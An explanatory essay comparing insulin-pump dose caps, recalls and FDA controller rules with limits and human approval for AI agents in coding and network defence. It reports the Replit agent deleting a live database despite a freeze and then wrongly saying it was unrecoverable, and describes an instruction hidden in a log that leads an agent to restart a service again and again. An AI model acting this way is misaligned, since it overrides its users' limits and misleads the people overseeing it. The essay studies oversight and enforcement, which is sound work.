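Smaller failures can also be frequent even when emergencies are rare. *Glycemic Outcomes Persist for up to 2 Years in Very Young Children* followed young children on Omnipod 5 and recorded one severe low and one case of ketoacidosis, or 0.9 of each per 100 person-years. It also recorded 52 episodes of high glucose with raised ketones, an early warning of ketoacidosis, and about a third of the children had at least one. Investigators judged 20 of these episodes related to the device and another 23 possibly related. Families had an equipment fault about once every three months, usually in the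 Pod. Presumably adults caught most of these problems before they became emergencies.

### Faults that stop insulin

The FDA classifies a recall as Class I when continued use of the product could cause serious injury or death. Its notices give the number of injuries that the manufacturer has linked to the fault. This number is a count, not a rate, so it can be high for a widely used product even if the fault is rare.

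The largest recent injury count involves a safety feature. Some Tandem Mobi pumps falsely detect a blockage and suspend insulin until the user acknowledges the alarm and resumes delivery. By 28 October 2026, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths, according to Newsroom America's *FDA: Tandem Diabetes Recalls Tandem Mobi Insulin Pumps Over False Occlusion Alarms* (2026).

Suspending insulin does little harm when the tube is blocked, because the insulin isn't getting through anyway. When the alarm is false, the suspension itself cuts off the insulin, which is the problem the detector is meant to catch. The remaining safeguard is a person who hears the alarm. Someone who needs 1.1 units an hour and sleeps through the alarm for six hours misses 6.6 units.

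A less sensitive detector would give fewer false alarms but miss more real faults. In an earlier change to the Mobi, Tandem raised the specified maximum time for detecting a blockage from 36 to 72 hours, according to an FDA document. By 72 hours, many users would be due to change their infusion set anyway.

In 2026, some Omnipod 5 Pods delivered too little insulin because it leaked inside the Pod through a small tear in the tubing. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* reports 476 serious injuries and no deaths by 17 April. Only some leaks set off an alarm. The algorithm could respond to rising glucose only by ordering more insulin, which could leak too. The system might alert the user after long enough at maximum delivery. A person who noticed that glucose wasn't responding to insulin and changed the Pod was a better safeguard, but the next Pod in the box might leak as well.

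Parts that have nothing to do with calculating doses can also stop insulin delivery. In early 2024, a version of Tandem's t:connect phone app kept crashing and restarting, and the extra Bluetooth traffic drained pump batteries until some pumps shut down. The FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* lists 224 injuries by mid-April 2024. Tandem's first update did not fix the problem for everyone, and the company released another in August. Low-battery alerts could protect only users who saw them in time to charge the pump.

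In some units of the t:slim X2, the pump that the app could drain, a speaker fault could also trigger an error that stopped insulin delivery. ACP's *Diabetes devices recalled, generics approved* (2025) reports 700 adverse events and 59 injuries. According to the FDA, the Mobi had a similar weakness, because its software could wrongly detect a failure in the motor that vibrates to alert the user. Stopping a pump that can no longer warn anyone may be reasonable, but the person then loses insulin because of a fault in the alarm.

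### Why a cap can't detect a wrong reading

In November 2025, Abbott recalled some FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors because they read too low. By 7 January 2026, it had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. The FDA warns that people may respond to false low readings by eating too much carbohydrate or skipping insulin. It doesn't say how many of those affected used automated insulin delivery. An automated system acting on the same readings would wrongly withhold insulin.

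Abbott had the reverse problem in 2024, when a small number of Libre 3 sensors read too high. The FDA notice lists two injuries. Insulin caps are meant for false highs like these, but they do not detect the error.

Suppose two people both have a sensor reading of 250 mg/dL, but one is really at 250 and the other is at 120. The algorithm calculates the same dose for both, and the cap allows it in both cases because the cap is a fixed limit that doesn't depend on actual glucose. With OpenAPS's suggested cap of 3.9 units in the earlier example, the automatic insulin could lower glucose by 156 mg/dL. That would take the first person to 94, which is fine, but the second would need about 29 grams of carbohydrate to stay at 80. The cap keeps that amount manageable, but someone still has to notice the error and eat.

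A cap on insulin doesn't protect against a false low glucose reading, because the algorithm has already cut insulin to zero. A minimum dose would limit how far the algorithm could cut insulin, but it would be dangerous whenever the low was real. A second source of information should catch a false low. Abbott told users to check with a blood glucose meter when a reading didn't match their symptoms, but high glucose often causes no obvious symptoms at first, and a sleeping person won't notice a mismatch. Omnipod 5's alarm after a long insulin suspension is a slower form of the same check.

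### A missing zero and a confirmation screen

People can approve a dose without noticing an entry error. In 2023, Insulet found that its Omnipod 5 app for Android ignored a decimal point if it was the first character typed. A user who entered ".2" for 0.2 units got 2 units, and ".20" could become 20. The FDA's *Insulet Corporation Recalls Omnipod 5 Android App due to a Software Error* reports two injuries, no deaths, and 28,919 devices recalled in the United States.

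The app showed the wrong number on the calculator screen and again on a confirmation screen, and delivered nothing until the user confirmed the dose, so users had two chances to catch each error. Evidently, either they caught many of the errors or few people typed doses that way, but nobody knows how many wrong doses users confirmed without being hurt.

A cap on single boluses would catch only the larger mistake. AAPS, for instance, limits a child's bolus to 5 units, which would block 20 units but not 2. Yet 2 units could be very dangerous for someone who wanted 0.2, because people who need such small doses are often small children. If a child's glucose falls by 150 mg/dL per unit, the extra 1.8 units could lower it by 270 mg/dL.

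Insulet fixed the Android app within about a month, but similar faults turned up on the iPhone. According to a 2025 FDA record, the app could read 0.1 units as 1 if the phone used a comma as the decimal separator. Another record describes a fault that could duplicate a digit if the user pressed a key while magnifying the entry field. These ordinary mistakes in form design matter because the pump will deliver whatever dose the user confirms.

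### Hazard analysis before release

A crashing phone app can empty an insulin pump's battery, a hazard that testing the sensor, the algorithm and the pump separately would not reveal. System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method, is meant to find hazards that arise from such interactions. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts STPA for AI. One of its three case studies is an insulin-dosing algorithm, under development in Canada, that uses reinforcement learning to tailor doses to each person and acts without human approval.

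An STPA analyst begins with the losses to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them, then diagrams every controller, what it controls and what feedback it gets. For each control action, the analyst asks when taking it, omitting it or mistiming it would be dangerous. Finally, the analyst works out how each unsafe action could happen.

Suspending insulin is right when glucose is falling towards a low, but dangerous when glucose is high and rising. A false blockage alarm, a sensor that reads too low or an empty battery could all cause a dangerous suspension. An analyst tracing the cause of an empty battery would then check everything that uses power, including the Bluetooth link to the phone. A diagram with only a sensor, an algorithm and a pump would leave that link out. The method makes such faults easier to find, but it still depends on someone thinking to put the phone in the diagram.

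### What US rules require of the controller

US law treats the dosing software as a medical device in its own right, called an "interoperable automated glycemic controller". The FDA created the category when it authorised Control-IQ in December 2019. The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) sets out the requirements, which are in 21 CFR 862.1356. Pumps and glucose sensors have separate rules.

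| Requirement for the controller | What it guards against | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical data from the intended users in realistic situations | Limits that work on paper but not in people | Emergencies too rare to appear in a trial |
| A human-factors study showing that intended users can operate it safely | Confusing screens, alarms and instructions | Errors under conditions nobody tried, such as unusual phone settings |
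| Safe therapy when communication fails and when it returns | Lost commands and missed faults | Software errors that appear only after certain gaps |
| Safe operation when data falls outside specified bounds | Impossible or corrupted values | Wrong readings that look normal |
| Logs of commands, confirmations, malfunctions, alarms and connections | Faults that nobody can trace | The first injuries, because logs help only afterwards |
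| Glucose sensors and pumps that meet set specifications | Connected devices of unknown quality | Faulty batches of an approved device |

The regulation lets the manufacturer choose the maximum dose, how long a system may run without sensor data, and settings such as Omnipod's multiple of four and Control-IQ's 60% corrections. The manufacturer then has to link every hazard it has identified to a control and show that each control works in the finished device.

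Those numbers are therefore safe only for the use the manufacturer tested them in. According to the FDA, Tandem's newer algorithm, Control-IQ+, is for use with two insulins, NovoLog and Humalog, at a standard strength of 100 units per millilitre, and with compatible sensors and pumps. The strength matters because a pump measures insulin by volume. If someone filled it with insulin twice as concentrated, a cap of 3.9 units would let through 7.8, and the log would still look normal. The regulation requires the label to name the compatible insulins and devices, and to rule out use in children unless there is evidence that it is safe for them, but there is no comparable test regime for AI agents.

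Testing a system for a specific use still misses some faults. In February 2025, Tandem warned customers about software that could misjudge glucose trends around a gap in sensor data if the reading was above 255 mg/dL at the start or end of the gap. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) says this could lead to too much or too little insulin and attributes the fault to a change in software design. The regulation calls for safe therapy when a connection returns, so the situation was foreseeable and the tests should have covered it. Tandem told users to turn Control-IQ+ off and run the pump on its programmed settings until they had a fix.

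*FDA recall Z-0232-2026* describes another defect, in which some versions of the same software could give an unexpected automatic correction bolus when paired with a Dexcom G7. A pump and a sensor that each work well can still fail together, so the label has to list exact combinations, and every new sensor or software version needs its own tests.

People also use approved systems in ways that nobody tested. Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta (2026), in *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security*, point out that trials can cover only a sample of situations and that simulations only approximate the rest. They propose software that detects departures from normal use and alerts someone. Their example is a meal the user hasn't announced, which they try to recognise by turning glucose and insulin records into images. The research system that supplied their data also limited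 manual corrections to 2 units on top of a meal bolus, a cap that would work even if the detector failed. The study had usable records of only 55 snacks from five people, far too few to show that the detector would work for a wider group.

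## Which AI agents must act before a person can review the action?

Few AI agents make decisions that a person has no time to review, though agents that defend networks sometimes do. Coding agents mostly act without approval because they would otherwise ask too often, and overnight agents do so because nobody is awake to answer. In all three settings, some actions can still wait for a person to review them.

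### Network defence and repair

Ghanem gives three examples of security work that must happen before a person can be consulted: slowing a burst of login attempts that use stolen passwords, diverting a flood of traffic meant to knock a service offline, and quarantining a computer that is sending out data. In each case, the harm grows while an analyst reads the alert.

Repairs to networks and cloud services can be nearly as urgent. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes an agent that has five minutes to handle each alert for a telecoms network. It repairs low-priority faults alone but must pass faults of the two most serious grades to a person. The paper uses the case to illustrate a design and reports no results from running it.

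The five-minute limit applies to every alert, so which faults the agent may repair also depends on how much harm a wrong repair could do. A wrong repair might cut off a few customers if the fault is minor, but it could spread a major outage. Waiting for an engineer is acceptable when a wrong repair could do more harm than the delay, provided that an engineer is on duty.

In another of Huang and Zhou's cases, an agent helps emergency nurses judge how urgently a patient needs care. It has only 60 seconds, but it makes recommendations rather than decisions. The nurse can still decide in that time because they are already with the patient and have to make the judgement anyway.

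### Coding agents and overnight agents

A coding agent rarely has to act within minutes. According to Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, an agent asked to reorganise login code may request approval dozens of times, once for each file it changes, command it runs or outside service it calls. If the developer is away at lunch for an hour, the only harm is that the task finishes an hour late. But answering 40 requests at 30 seconds each would take the developer 20 minutes for a single task, and each request would interrupt their other work.

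Waiting for a person's approval still makes sense for the few requests with serious consequences. In 2026, Anthropic ended routine approval prompts in its coding agent, Claude Code, for most of its subscribers. The announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that customers depend on) themselves.

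The same announcement describes overnight research agents at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company. The agents try out changes that might raise scores on Nuro's tests, and engineers review the finished code changes in the morning and decide whether to adopt them. Only the intermediate steps, such as running an experiment, have to happen unsupervised. If an agent stopped at 1 a.m. to ask a question, Nuro would lose a night's work, but an artificial pancreas can't leave its user without insulin until morning.

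These reasons can also combine. A security agent might get thousands of alerts at 3 a.m., when no reviewer is awake, and some might need a response within seconds. Hiring a night shift would provide reviewers, but they would still have too many alerts and too little time.

### How often people approve

Most agents on the market have relied on human approval. Wang and colleagues examined 21 production systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 asked users to approve individual actions while the agent was running. Sixteen let users set boundaries, such as which folders the agent could access, and 14 let them write rules. None used intent anchoring, in which software checks each action against the user's original request.

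Wang and colleagues take this as large-scale evidence that human participation is more reliable than automated judgement. They also argue that a request such as "fix this bug" leaves out things only the user knows, and that an attacker who can manipulate the agent may be able to manipulate an AI model that checks it. Those are good reasons to ask people something. But the survey shows what companies chose to sell, not whether approval prompts catch mistakes. Companies could have chosen the prompts because they are easy to build and leave the user responsible for the outcome.

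The situation has also changed since April. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for its individual and team plans. An AI classifier now decides whether actions may go ahead, partly by checking whether the user authorised them. This is close to the method that Wang and colleagues did not find in any production system.

Anthropic made the change partly because of its own data. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and the August announcement put the figure at 97%. A high approval rate proves little by itself, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 of 100 commands if 97 were harmless.

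Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work, so they don't accept everything out of habit. A plan is short enough to read and lets users decide on a lot of work at once. But rejecting a plan is also an ordinary way to ask for a different approach, so many of those rejections probably had nothing to do with safety.

In a more direct test of whether people notice danger, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, whereas auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed six that testers refused.

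The testers were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer would. They also knew somebody was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. But the gap is too large for any of these factors to explain easily.

The experiment suggests that few people check every action carefully, but it doesn't show that the classifier is better than someone who does. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, the classifier missed 17%. Anthropic said then that switching to auto mode was arguably a step backwards for such a reviewer.

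Data from real use supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The percentages also don't show how common such harm is across all sessions, since most are never flagged.

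Many users had already stopped approving actions before Anthropic changed the default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

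Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That fits the figures, but stepping in works only while the user is watching. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% ran for more than 45 minutes in early January, long enough for a user to stop watching. People were also less involved in harder tasks. On Anthropic's developer platform, they were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex.

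### How approval becomes a reflex

In the same study, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled actions were irreversible. Sending an email to a customer is one example. The estimate is rough because a model classified the actions, often without information about the wider system. If the estimate is about right, a person who approves every action will review about 124 reversible actions for each irreversible one.

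A developer probably reads the first few commands, but nearly all of them turn out to be harmless. Approving takes one keystroke, while refusing stops the work and means explaining what to do instead. A mistaken approval often has no visible effect for hours, if ever, so the developer gets little feedback. After a while, careful reading seems only to cause delay, and the developer presses the key as soon as the prompt appears. Wang and colleagues say that users become "OK-button machines", and compare this with browser security warnings, which people clicked through without reading more than 90% of the time.

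The tester experiment shows a decline of this kind. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Part of the drop may have come from differences between people, since testers who click quickly get through more prompts. But older research on automation would also predict a decline. Ghanem cites work by Parasuraman and Manzey showing that people who monitor a usually reliable machine become complacent, that experts do so as well as novices, and that training does little to prevent it.

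Tired users also turn the prompts off. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had bypassed permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. Choosing "don't ask again" for a harmless command can let a harmful one through later. Wang and colleagues point out that these permissions only grow, because the systems have no principled way to narrow them.

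To keep reviewers alert, Ghanem suggests inserting known faults and measuring how many the reviewer catches, much as Anthropic did with its testers. Ghanem also suggests having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's recommendation. Both methods take time, so they suit a handful of important decisions a day but would make the problem worse if applied to every command.

### Faster defence and faster attacks

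The best evidence for letting software work without people comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the 2025 final, teams' systems had to find and repair software flaws without any human help. According to Ghanem, the systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted (86%) and produced accepted patches for 68% of those they found. They also found 18 previously unknown flaws in real open-source software and patched 11 of them. Each task cost about $152 on average.

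The contest shows that people aren't always necessary for this work, although some of the flaws the systems found never got an accepted patch. It doesn't show that people are too slow, because the rules kept them out. In ordinary use, a patch for a flaw that nobody is exploiting can usually wait a day for review. Automatic testing is a better reason than speed for letting such systems run alone, because a test can show whether a patch works before anyone installs it.

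Defenders may have less time to wait for human approval once attackers use the same kind of technology. Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that software makers were issuing patches at record rates in September 2026, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", software originally designed for testing an organisation's own defences.

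According to the agency's description of the incidents, quoted in *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026), the frameworks tried to break into one internet-facing service after another in quick succession, knocking some offline and giving attackers a foothold in others. The agency said that attackers could now work more quickly, persistently and cheaply, although neither the weaknesses nor the tools were new.

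The weaknesses were familiar, so organisations could in principle have fixed them weeks earlier, with as much human review as they wanted. Fast automatic defence is mainly for attacks already under way. It may be easier against these attackers because they give up stealth for speed, according to *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026), and noisy attacks are presumably easier to recognise.

Defenders still can't just match the attackers' speed. David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and cited a security researcher's maxim that attackers' problems are technical while defenders' problems are political. An attacker loses very little if their agent crashes a hospital's booking system, but if the hospital's own agent crashes it, patients miss appointments and someone at the hospital is held responsible.

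### Ghanem's levels and criteria

Ghanem's framework assigns a maximum level of autonomy to each type of action, so the same agent may take some actions alone and need approval for others. Its five levels adapt an older scale from automation research.

| Level | What the machine does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Manual | May supply information | Perform the action |
| 1. Advisory | Proposes an action | Decide and act |
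| 2. Approved autonomy | Prepares the action and carries it out once approved | Approve each action, after forming their own view |
| 3. Bounded autonomy | Acts alone within a pre-authorised envelope | Set the envelope, veto actions in real time and audit a sample afterwards |
| 4. Full autonomy | Acts alone | Learn of the action afterwards, if at all |

Five properties of an action determine its maximum level:

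- **Consequence** is how much harm the action does if it is wrong.
- **Reversibility** is whether, and how quickly, someone can undo it. Ghanem considers this the most important of the five.
- **Time-criticality** is the ratio of decision window to review time described earlier.
- **Verifiability** is whether something independent of the agent can check the action. A fixed test counts for more than a second AI model, which may share the agent's blind spots.
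- **Adversarial exposure** is whether an attacker can influence the information behind the action, or whether the action changes the AI system itself, for example its training data or detection thresholds.

A July 2025 incident shows why reversibility ranks so high. A coding agent on the Replit platform deleted a live production database during a declared freeze, despite an instruction not to change anything. The data survived because the platform had a snapshot. Afterwards, Replit separated development data from production data and made changes easier to undo.

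An action can run at level 4 only if it is easy to undo, has minor consequences, can be checked independently and is hard for an attacker to influence. Removing duplicate security alerts meets all four conditions. An action can run at level 3 if it meets three of them, or if it is too urgent for review and is either reversible or independently checkable. Level 2 is for actions that have serious consequences or are hard to undo, when there is time for a proper review. The machine may only advise if nobody can check the action independently and the action either has serious consequences or is open to an attacker's influence.

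People always make some decisions, including whether to change an envelope, replace a model or switch off a safeguard. Ghanem assigns these decisions to a named "accountable owner", who must be independent of the team that builds or runs the models.

### Blocking an address and isolating a server

Suppose a login page is receiving thousands of password attempts a minute from one internet address, and an agent blocks that address for 15 minutes. If the agent is wrong and the address belongs to an office of 200 people, they can't log in until the block expires. It expires even if nobody notices the mistake, much as a temporary basal rate does in OpenAPS. Ghanem puts this action at level 3, with a limit on how many blocks the agent can impose and a later audit of a sample.

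The rule is less clear about this case than the answer suggests. Attackers can choose which addresses their traffic comes from, so they might cause the agent to block real customers. If no independent check can distinguish those customers from attackers, the action also meets the conditions for level 1, under which the agent could only advise. Ghanem doesn't explain which condition takes priority. Quick, automatic reversal seems to, which is reasonable as long as the blocks are short and few.

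Isolating a production server is harder. Suppose the agent suspects that an intruder has taken over a server that handles 40 orders a minute, and cuts it off from the network. If the agent is wrong and restoring the server takes 20 minutes, the business may lose 800 orders. Ghanem allows level 3 only if the organisation has an automatic way to restore the server and has tested it. Otherwise a person has to approve the isolation. Restoring the server doesn't recover the lost orders, so the envelope also has to limit which servers the agent can isolate.

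Approval comes too late if the intruder can finish copying the data before an analyst reviews the evidence. Without tested restoration, following the framework in effect means accepting that risk. Ghanem's general rule would allow an urgent action that is hard to undo if an independent check could confirm the threat, but the entry for production servers has no such exception. An organisation that can't accept the loss has to build and test the restoration beforehand, when people have time to review it.

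### Who decides what counts as reversible?

The main objection to the framework is that it leaves the thresholds to policy. It doesn't define how quickly an action must be undone to count as highly reversible, or how much harm makes a consequence high. Under the framework, one company could set the time limit for reversing an action at an hour and another at five minutes. If a server takes 20 minutes to restore, the first company's agent could act alone, while the second's would need approval.

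Ghanem acknowledges that this makes the framework easier to adopt but makes organisations harder to compare. Some flexibility is unavoidable, since 20 minutes offline has different consequences for a hospital than for a clothes shop, just as a safe insulin limit differs between people. But an accountable owner who sets the thresholds may also face pressure to make the agent faster, especially while attacks are increasing.

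The framework requires the owner to record the thresholds, but not to show that they are safe. US rules for insulin controllers also let the manufacturer choose the numbers, but require evidence that they work. Ghanem proposes useful measurements, such as how long it takes to halt the agent in a drill and how many planted faults reviewers catch. An organisation could use these to test its thresholds, but it would still have to decide what result is good enough.

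## Do hard limits carry over to AI agents?

Hard limits carry over well to an AI agent that takes one kind of action, such as blocking internet addresses, and poorly to one that can run any command on a computer. A cap on insulin works because an artificial pancreas meets five conditions, at least roughly. A general-purpose agent may meet none of them.

### What a cap on insulin depends on

A dosing algorithm controls one quantity, units of insulin, so a single number can limit it. Clinicians know roughly how much a unit lowers a particular person's glucose, and carbohydrate can offset a dose that was too large. All the insulin passes through one pump, where software can count it. The algorithm only calculates doses, so when a cap cuts a dose from 3 units to 2, it doesn't look for another way to deliver the third.

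One AI agent might only be able to block and unblock addresses on a company's firewall, the system that filters its network traffic, while another might be a coding agent with access to a command line.

| Condition | Artificial pancreas | Blocking agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One measurable action | Units of insulin | Number of blocks | No: commands have little in common |
| Roughly known effect | A fall in glucose per unit | One address loses access, though one person or hundreds may share it | Often unknown until the command runs |
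| Antidote | Carbohydrate | Removing the block | Backups for deleted data, nothing for leaked data |
| One actuator | The pump | The firewall | Files, databases, networks and outside services |
| No search for other routes | The algorithm only calculates doses | Holds if blocking is the agent's only tool | Often fails |

The blocking agent comes close enough to the artificial pancreas for designers to copy most of OpenAPS's methods.

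### Limiting how many blocks are in force

Suppose the agent is allowed to block up to 50 addresses a minute. One night it starts mistaking customers for attackers and blocks new addresses as fast as the limit allows. A person notices and halts it after 20 minutes.

| Limits besides the 50 a minute | Blocks in force at the halt | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | They stay until someone removes them |
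| Each block expires after 15 minutes | 750 | The last one ends 15 minutes later |
| No more than 500 blocks in force | 500 | They stay until someone removes them |
| Both | 500 | The last one ends 15 minutes later |

The rate cap slows the damage but sets no ceiling on it. With expiry, old blocks lapse as fast as the agent adds new ones once the first 15 minutes have passed, so the number levels off:

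*blocks in force = blocks per minute × minutes each block lasts = 50 × 15 = 750*

The cap of 500 stops the agent after ten minutes. Expiry and the cap both limit outstanding exposure, which is the combined remaining effect of actions already taken. Insulin on board is the same kind of measure for insulin doses already given.

These limits matter most when people are slow to react. If nobody halted the agent for three hours, the rate cap alone would allow 9,000 blocks, while the other totals would stay at 750 and 500.

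Even with both limits, the total harm could grow, because the agent could block 500 addresses for 15 minutes, then another 500, and reach 6,000 in three hours. OpenAPS's cap on insulin on board has the same gap. A separate limit on the night's total would close it. The agent could also keep renewing the same mistaken blocks, so the firewall would have to refuse a second or third renewal unless a person approved it.

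Repeating a block command does no harm, but other commands need rewording before they are safe to repeat. If a fault sends "add two servers" five times, the company gets ten extra servers, whereas sending "run six servers in total" five times still leaves it with six.

This case is harder than insulin dosing because an attacker, unlike glucose, can adapt to a cap. Someone with 5,000 addresses could use 500 to fill the cap and continue the attack from the rest. The designer therefore has to decide beforehand what happens when the agent reaches the cap. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a review of AI agents that run networks, describes such budgets as a mechanical point at which an agent must stop, escalate or roll back. Stopping would leave the attack running, so the firewall might switch to a measure that works for any number of addresses, such as slowing down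 every login. That would slightly inconvenience all customers instead of locking some out.

### Knight Capital's missing count

In August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because its software kept repeating orders it had already filled. The software was not AI, but it acted too fast for anyone to review each order. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), from the US markets regulator, the SEC, describes what went wrong.

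Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. An old part of the router's code had a counter that added up the shares bought or sold and stopped the router once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using that code in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter elsewhere and didn't retest the old code.

In July 2012, a technician at Knight Capital installed new code on only seven of the eight servers that routed its orders. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on old code, so on 1 August the eighth server started running the old code, without the counter that should have stopped it once an order was filled. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 19,000 trades per order. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were complete but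 didn't pass this on to the router.

Each order looked ordinary. Knight had a control on the price of individual orders, but it didn't cover these orders and couldn't have detected that they were duplicates anyway. Some trading groups had position limits, but those limits didn't count orders already sent and not yet filled, which is like capping insulin without counting the insulin on board.

The unexpected trades collected in an account with a $2 million position limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop the orders. By the end, the firm held about $3.5 billion of stocks it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of stocks it didn't own. If the positions grew evenly, they passed $2 million within the first second. Knight lost about 7% of the value of the positions, and the same rate of loss on $2 million would have been $140,000.

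Knight relied on people to watch the total. Its monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff noticed the growing positions when the market opened but couldn't quickly tell where they came from. While the router was still sending orders, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which made things worse because those servers then ran the old code too. A person who can halt the system should probably do so before trying to repair it. The SEC criticised Knight for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect.

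The rule Knight broke requires brokers to block orders that would take them over a preset total or that appear to be duplicates. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case brought under the rule, according to an SEC press release (2013).

### A code freeze that nothing enforced

Knight's $2 million limit was on record but not enforced. The same was true of the freeze that Replit's coding agent ignored in July 2025, when it deleted a live database. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then wrongly told its user, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, that the data could not be restored.

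According to Lemkin's company, SaaStr, the agent could delete the data because it had direct access to the live database while working on the app. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on enforcing limits on agents, notes that the agent had acknowledged the freeze, but that no software between the agent and the database enforced it.

An instruction influences which command the model chooses, while an enforced limit blocks a forbidden command even if the model chooses it. *Agent Contracts* (2026) calls these soft and hard enforcement and recommends using both. Telling an agent how much of its budget is left helps it plan, but the budget is enforced only if something outside the model can stop the agent.

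Replit then enforced a limit by separating development data from live data. According to Replit's documentation, the agent's sessions now connect to the development database. An agent that ignored a freeze should therefore reach only test data, and this protection doesn't depend on anyone declaring a freeze.

Hard limits can be enforced outside the model without slowing a fast agent down. *AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) describes a program that checks every action a coding agent proposes and allows it, refuses it or asks the user. The check took 0.2 milliseconds on average.

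Enforcement can also fail without anyone noticing. *Bounded Loops* reports a defect of this kind in its own system that was invisible from outside. According to the paper, asking which test would fail if someone deleted the enforcement would have revealed the defect. The same question might have saved Knight, since a test of the old code in 2005 could have shown that its counter no longer worked.

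### Harm without a common unit

Knight could have measured its exposure in dollars, but a coding agent might delete database rows, spend money and email customers in one task, and these effects have no obvious common unit. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) compares several ways of controlling agents, including fixed caps on rows, money or outside recipients, but it uses such caps only where a task has a natural threshold. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) also keeps separate counts of an agent's actions, the actions that change data or contact outsiders, and the amount of text the model processes.

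An agent can stay within each of its limits and still do harm through a combination of actions. Suppose it may delete up to 100 rows, spend up to $100 and email up to ten people. If it deletes 90 rows, spends $90 and emails nine people, all by mistake, it has broken no limit. The result could easily be worse than if it had only deleted 101 rows, which would have broken one.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes scoring each resource, such as a database, on a common scale from 0 to 1 for how much damage its use could cause, and giving the agent a total budget. If the budget is 0.5 and the agent has used 0.3, it can use only resources that score 0.2 or less. A cap on insulin on board similarly limits the next dose to the cap minus the insulin still active.

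The scores are much less certain than insulin sensitivity, however. A clinic can check a patient's sensitivity setting against months of glucose readings, but a company can't repeatedly damage its customer database to test whether the right score is 0.2 or 0.6. Past accidents and drills would help, though most of the scores would still be guesses.

A cumulative cap can also act too late if the software updates the total only after each action, as in *Agent Contracts*. The cap then blocks the next action but not the one that exceeds it, and a single command can delete a million rows. The agent therefore needs a limit on each action as well as on the total, just as OpenAPS caps both the rate of insulin delivery and the insulin on board.

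### Permitted steps that add up to harm

Du and colleagues describe an attacker who hides an instruction in a log file. The agent reads the log and repeatedly restarts a service, which it has permission to do. If each restart takes two minutes and the agent starts one every three minutes, the service is down for 40 minutes of every hour. A limit of three restarts an hour would cut that to six minutes. This kind of harm grows with repetition, so limiting the number of actions can contain it.

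Counting actions doesn't help when each step happens only once. An agent that may read confidential documents and send email can leak a document by reading it once and sending one email. Muruaga's system checks every request against what the agent has already done in the session. If the rules forbid sending email after reading a confidential document, the system refuses to send the email, even though the agent could have sent it before reading the document.

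Muruaga tested this by inserting the attacker's action directly into the agent's work, as if an attacker had taken over the model completely, so that the result didn't depend on the model resisting. On one standard set of tests, the share of attempts that leaked data fell to zero, from between 75% and 100% depending on the type of task.

That result holds only for combinations that someone has thought to forbid, and only within one session. If an agent copies a document into a shared folder today and an agent in another session emails it tomorrow, neither session contains both steps. A ban is also awkward when the agent's job requires the combination. For example, an agent that answers customers' questions has to read their records and then write to them.

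One email can contain a whole customer list, so a limit of three emails a day gives little protection against leaks. Expiry doesn't help either, because nobody can undo the leak once the recipient has the list. Deletion is easier to contain, since a company can keep backups or delay the deletion for a month.

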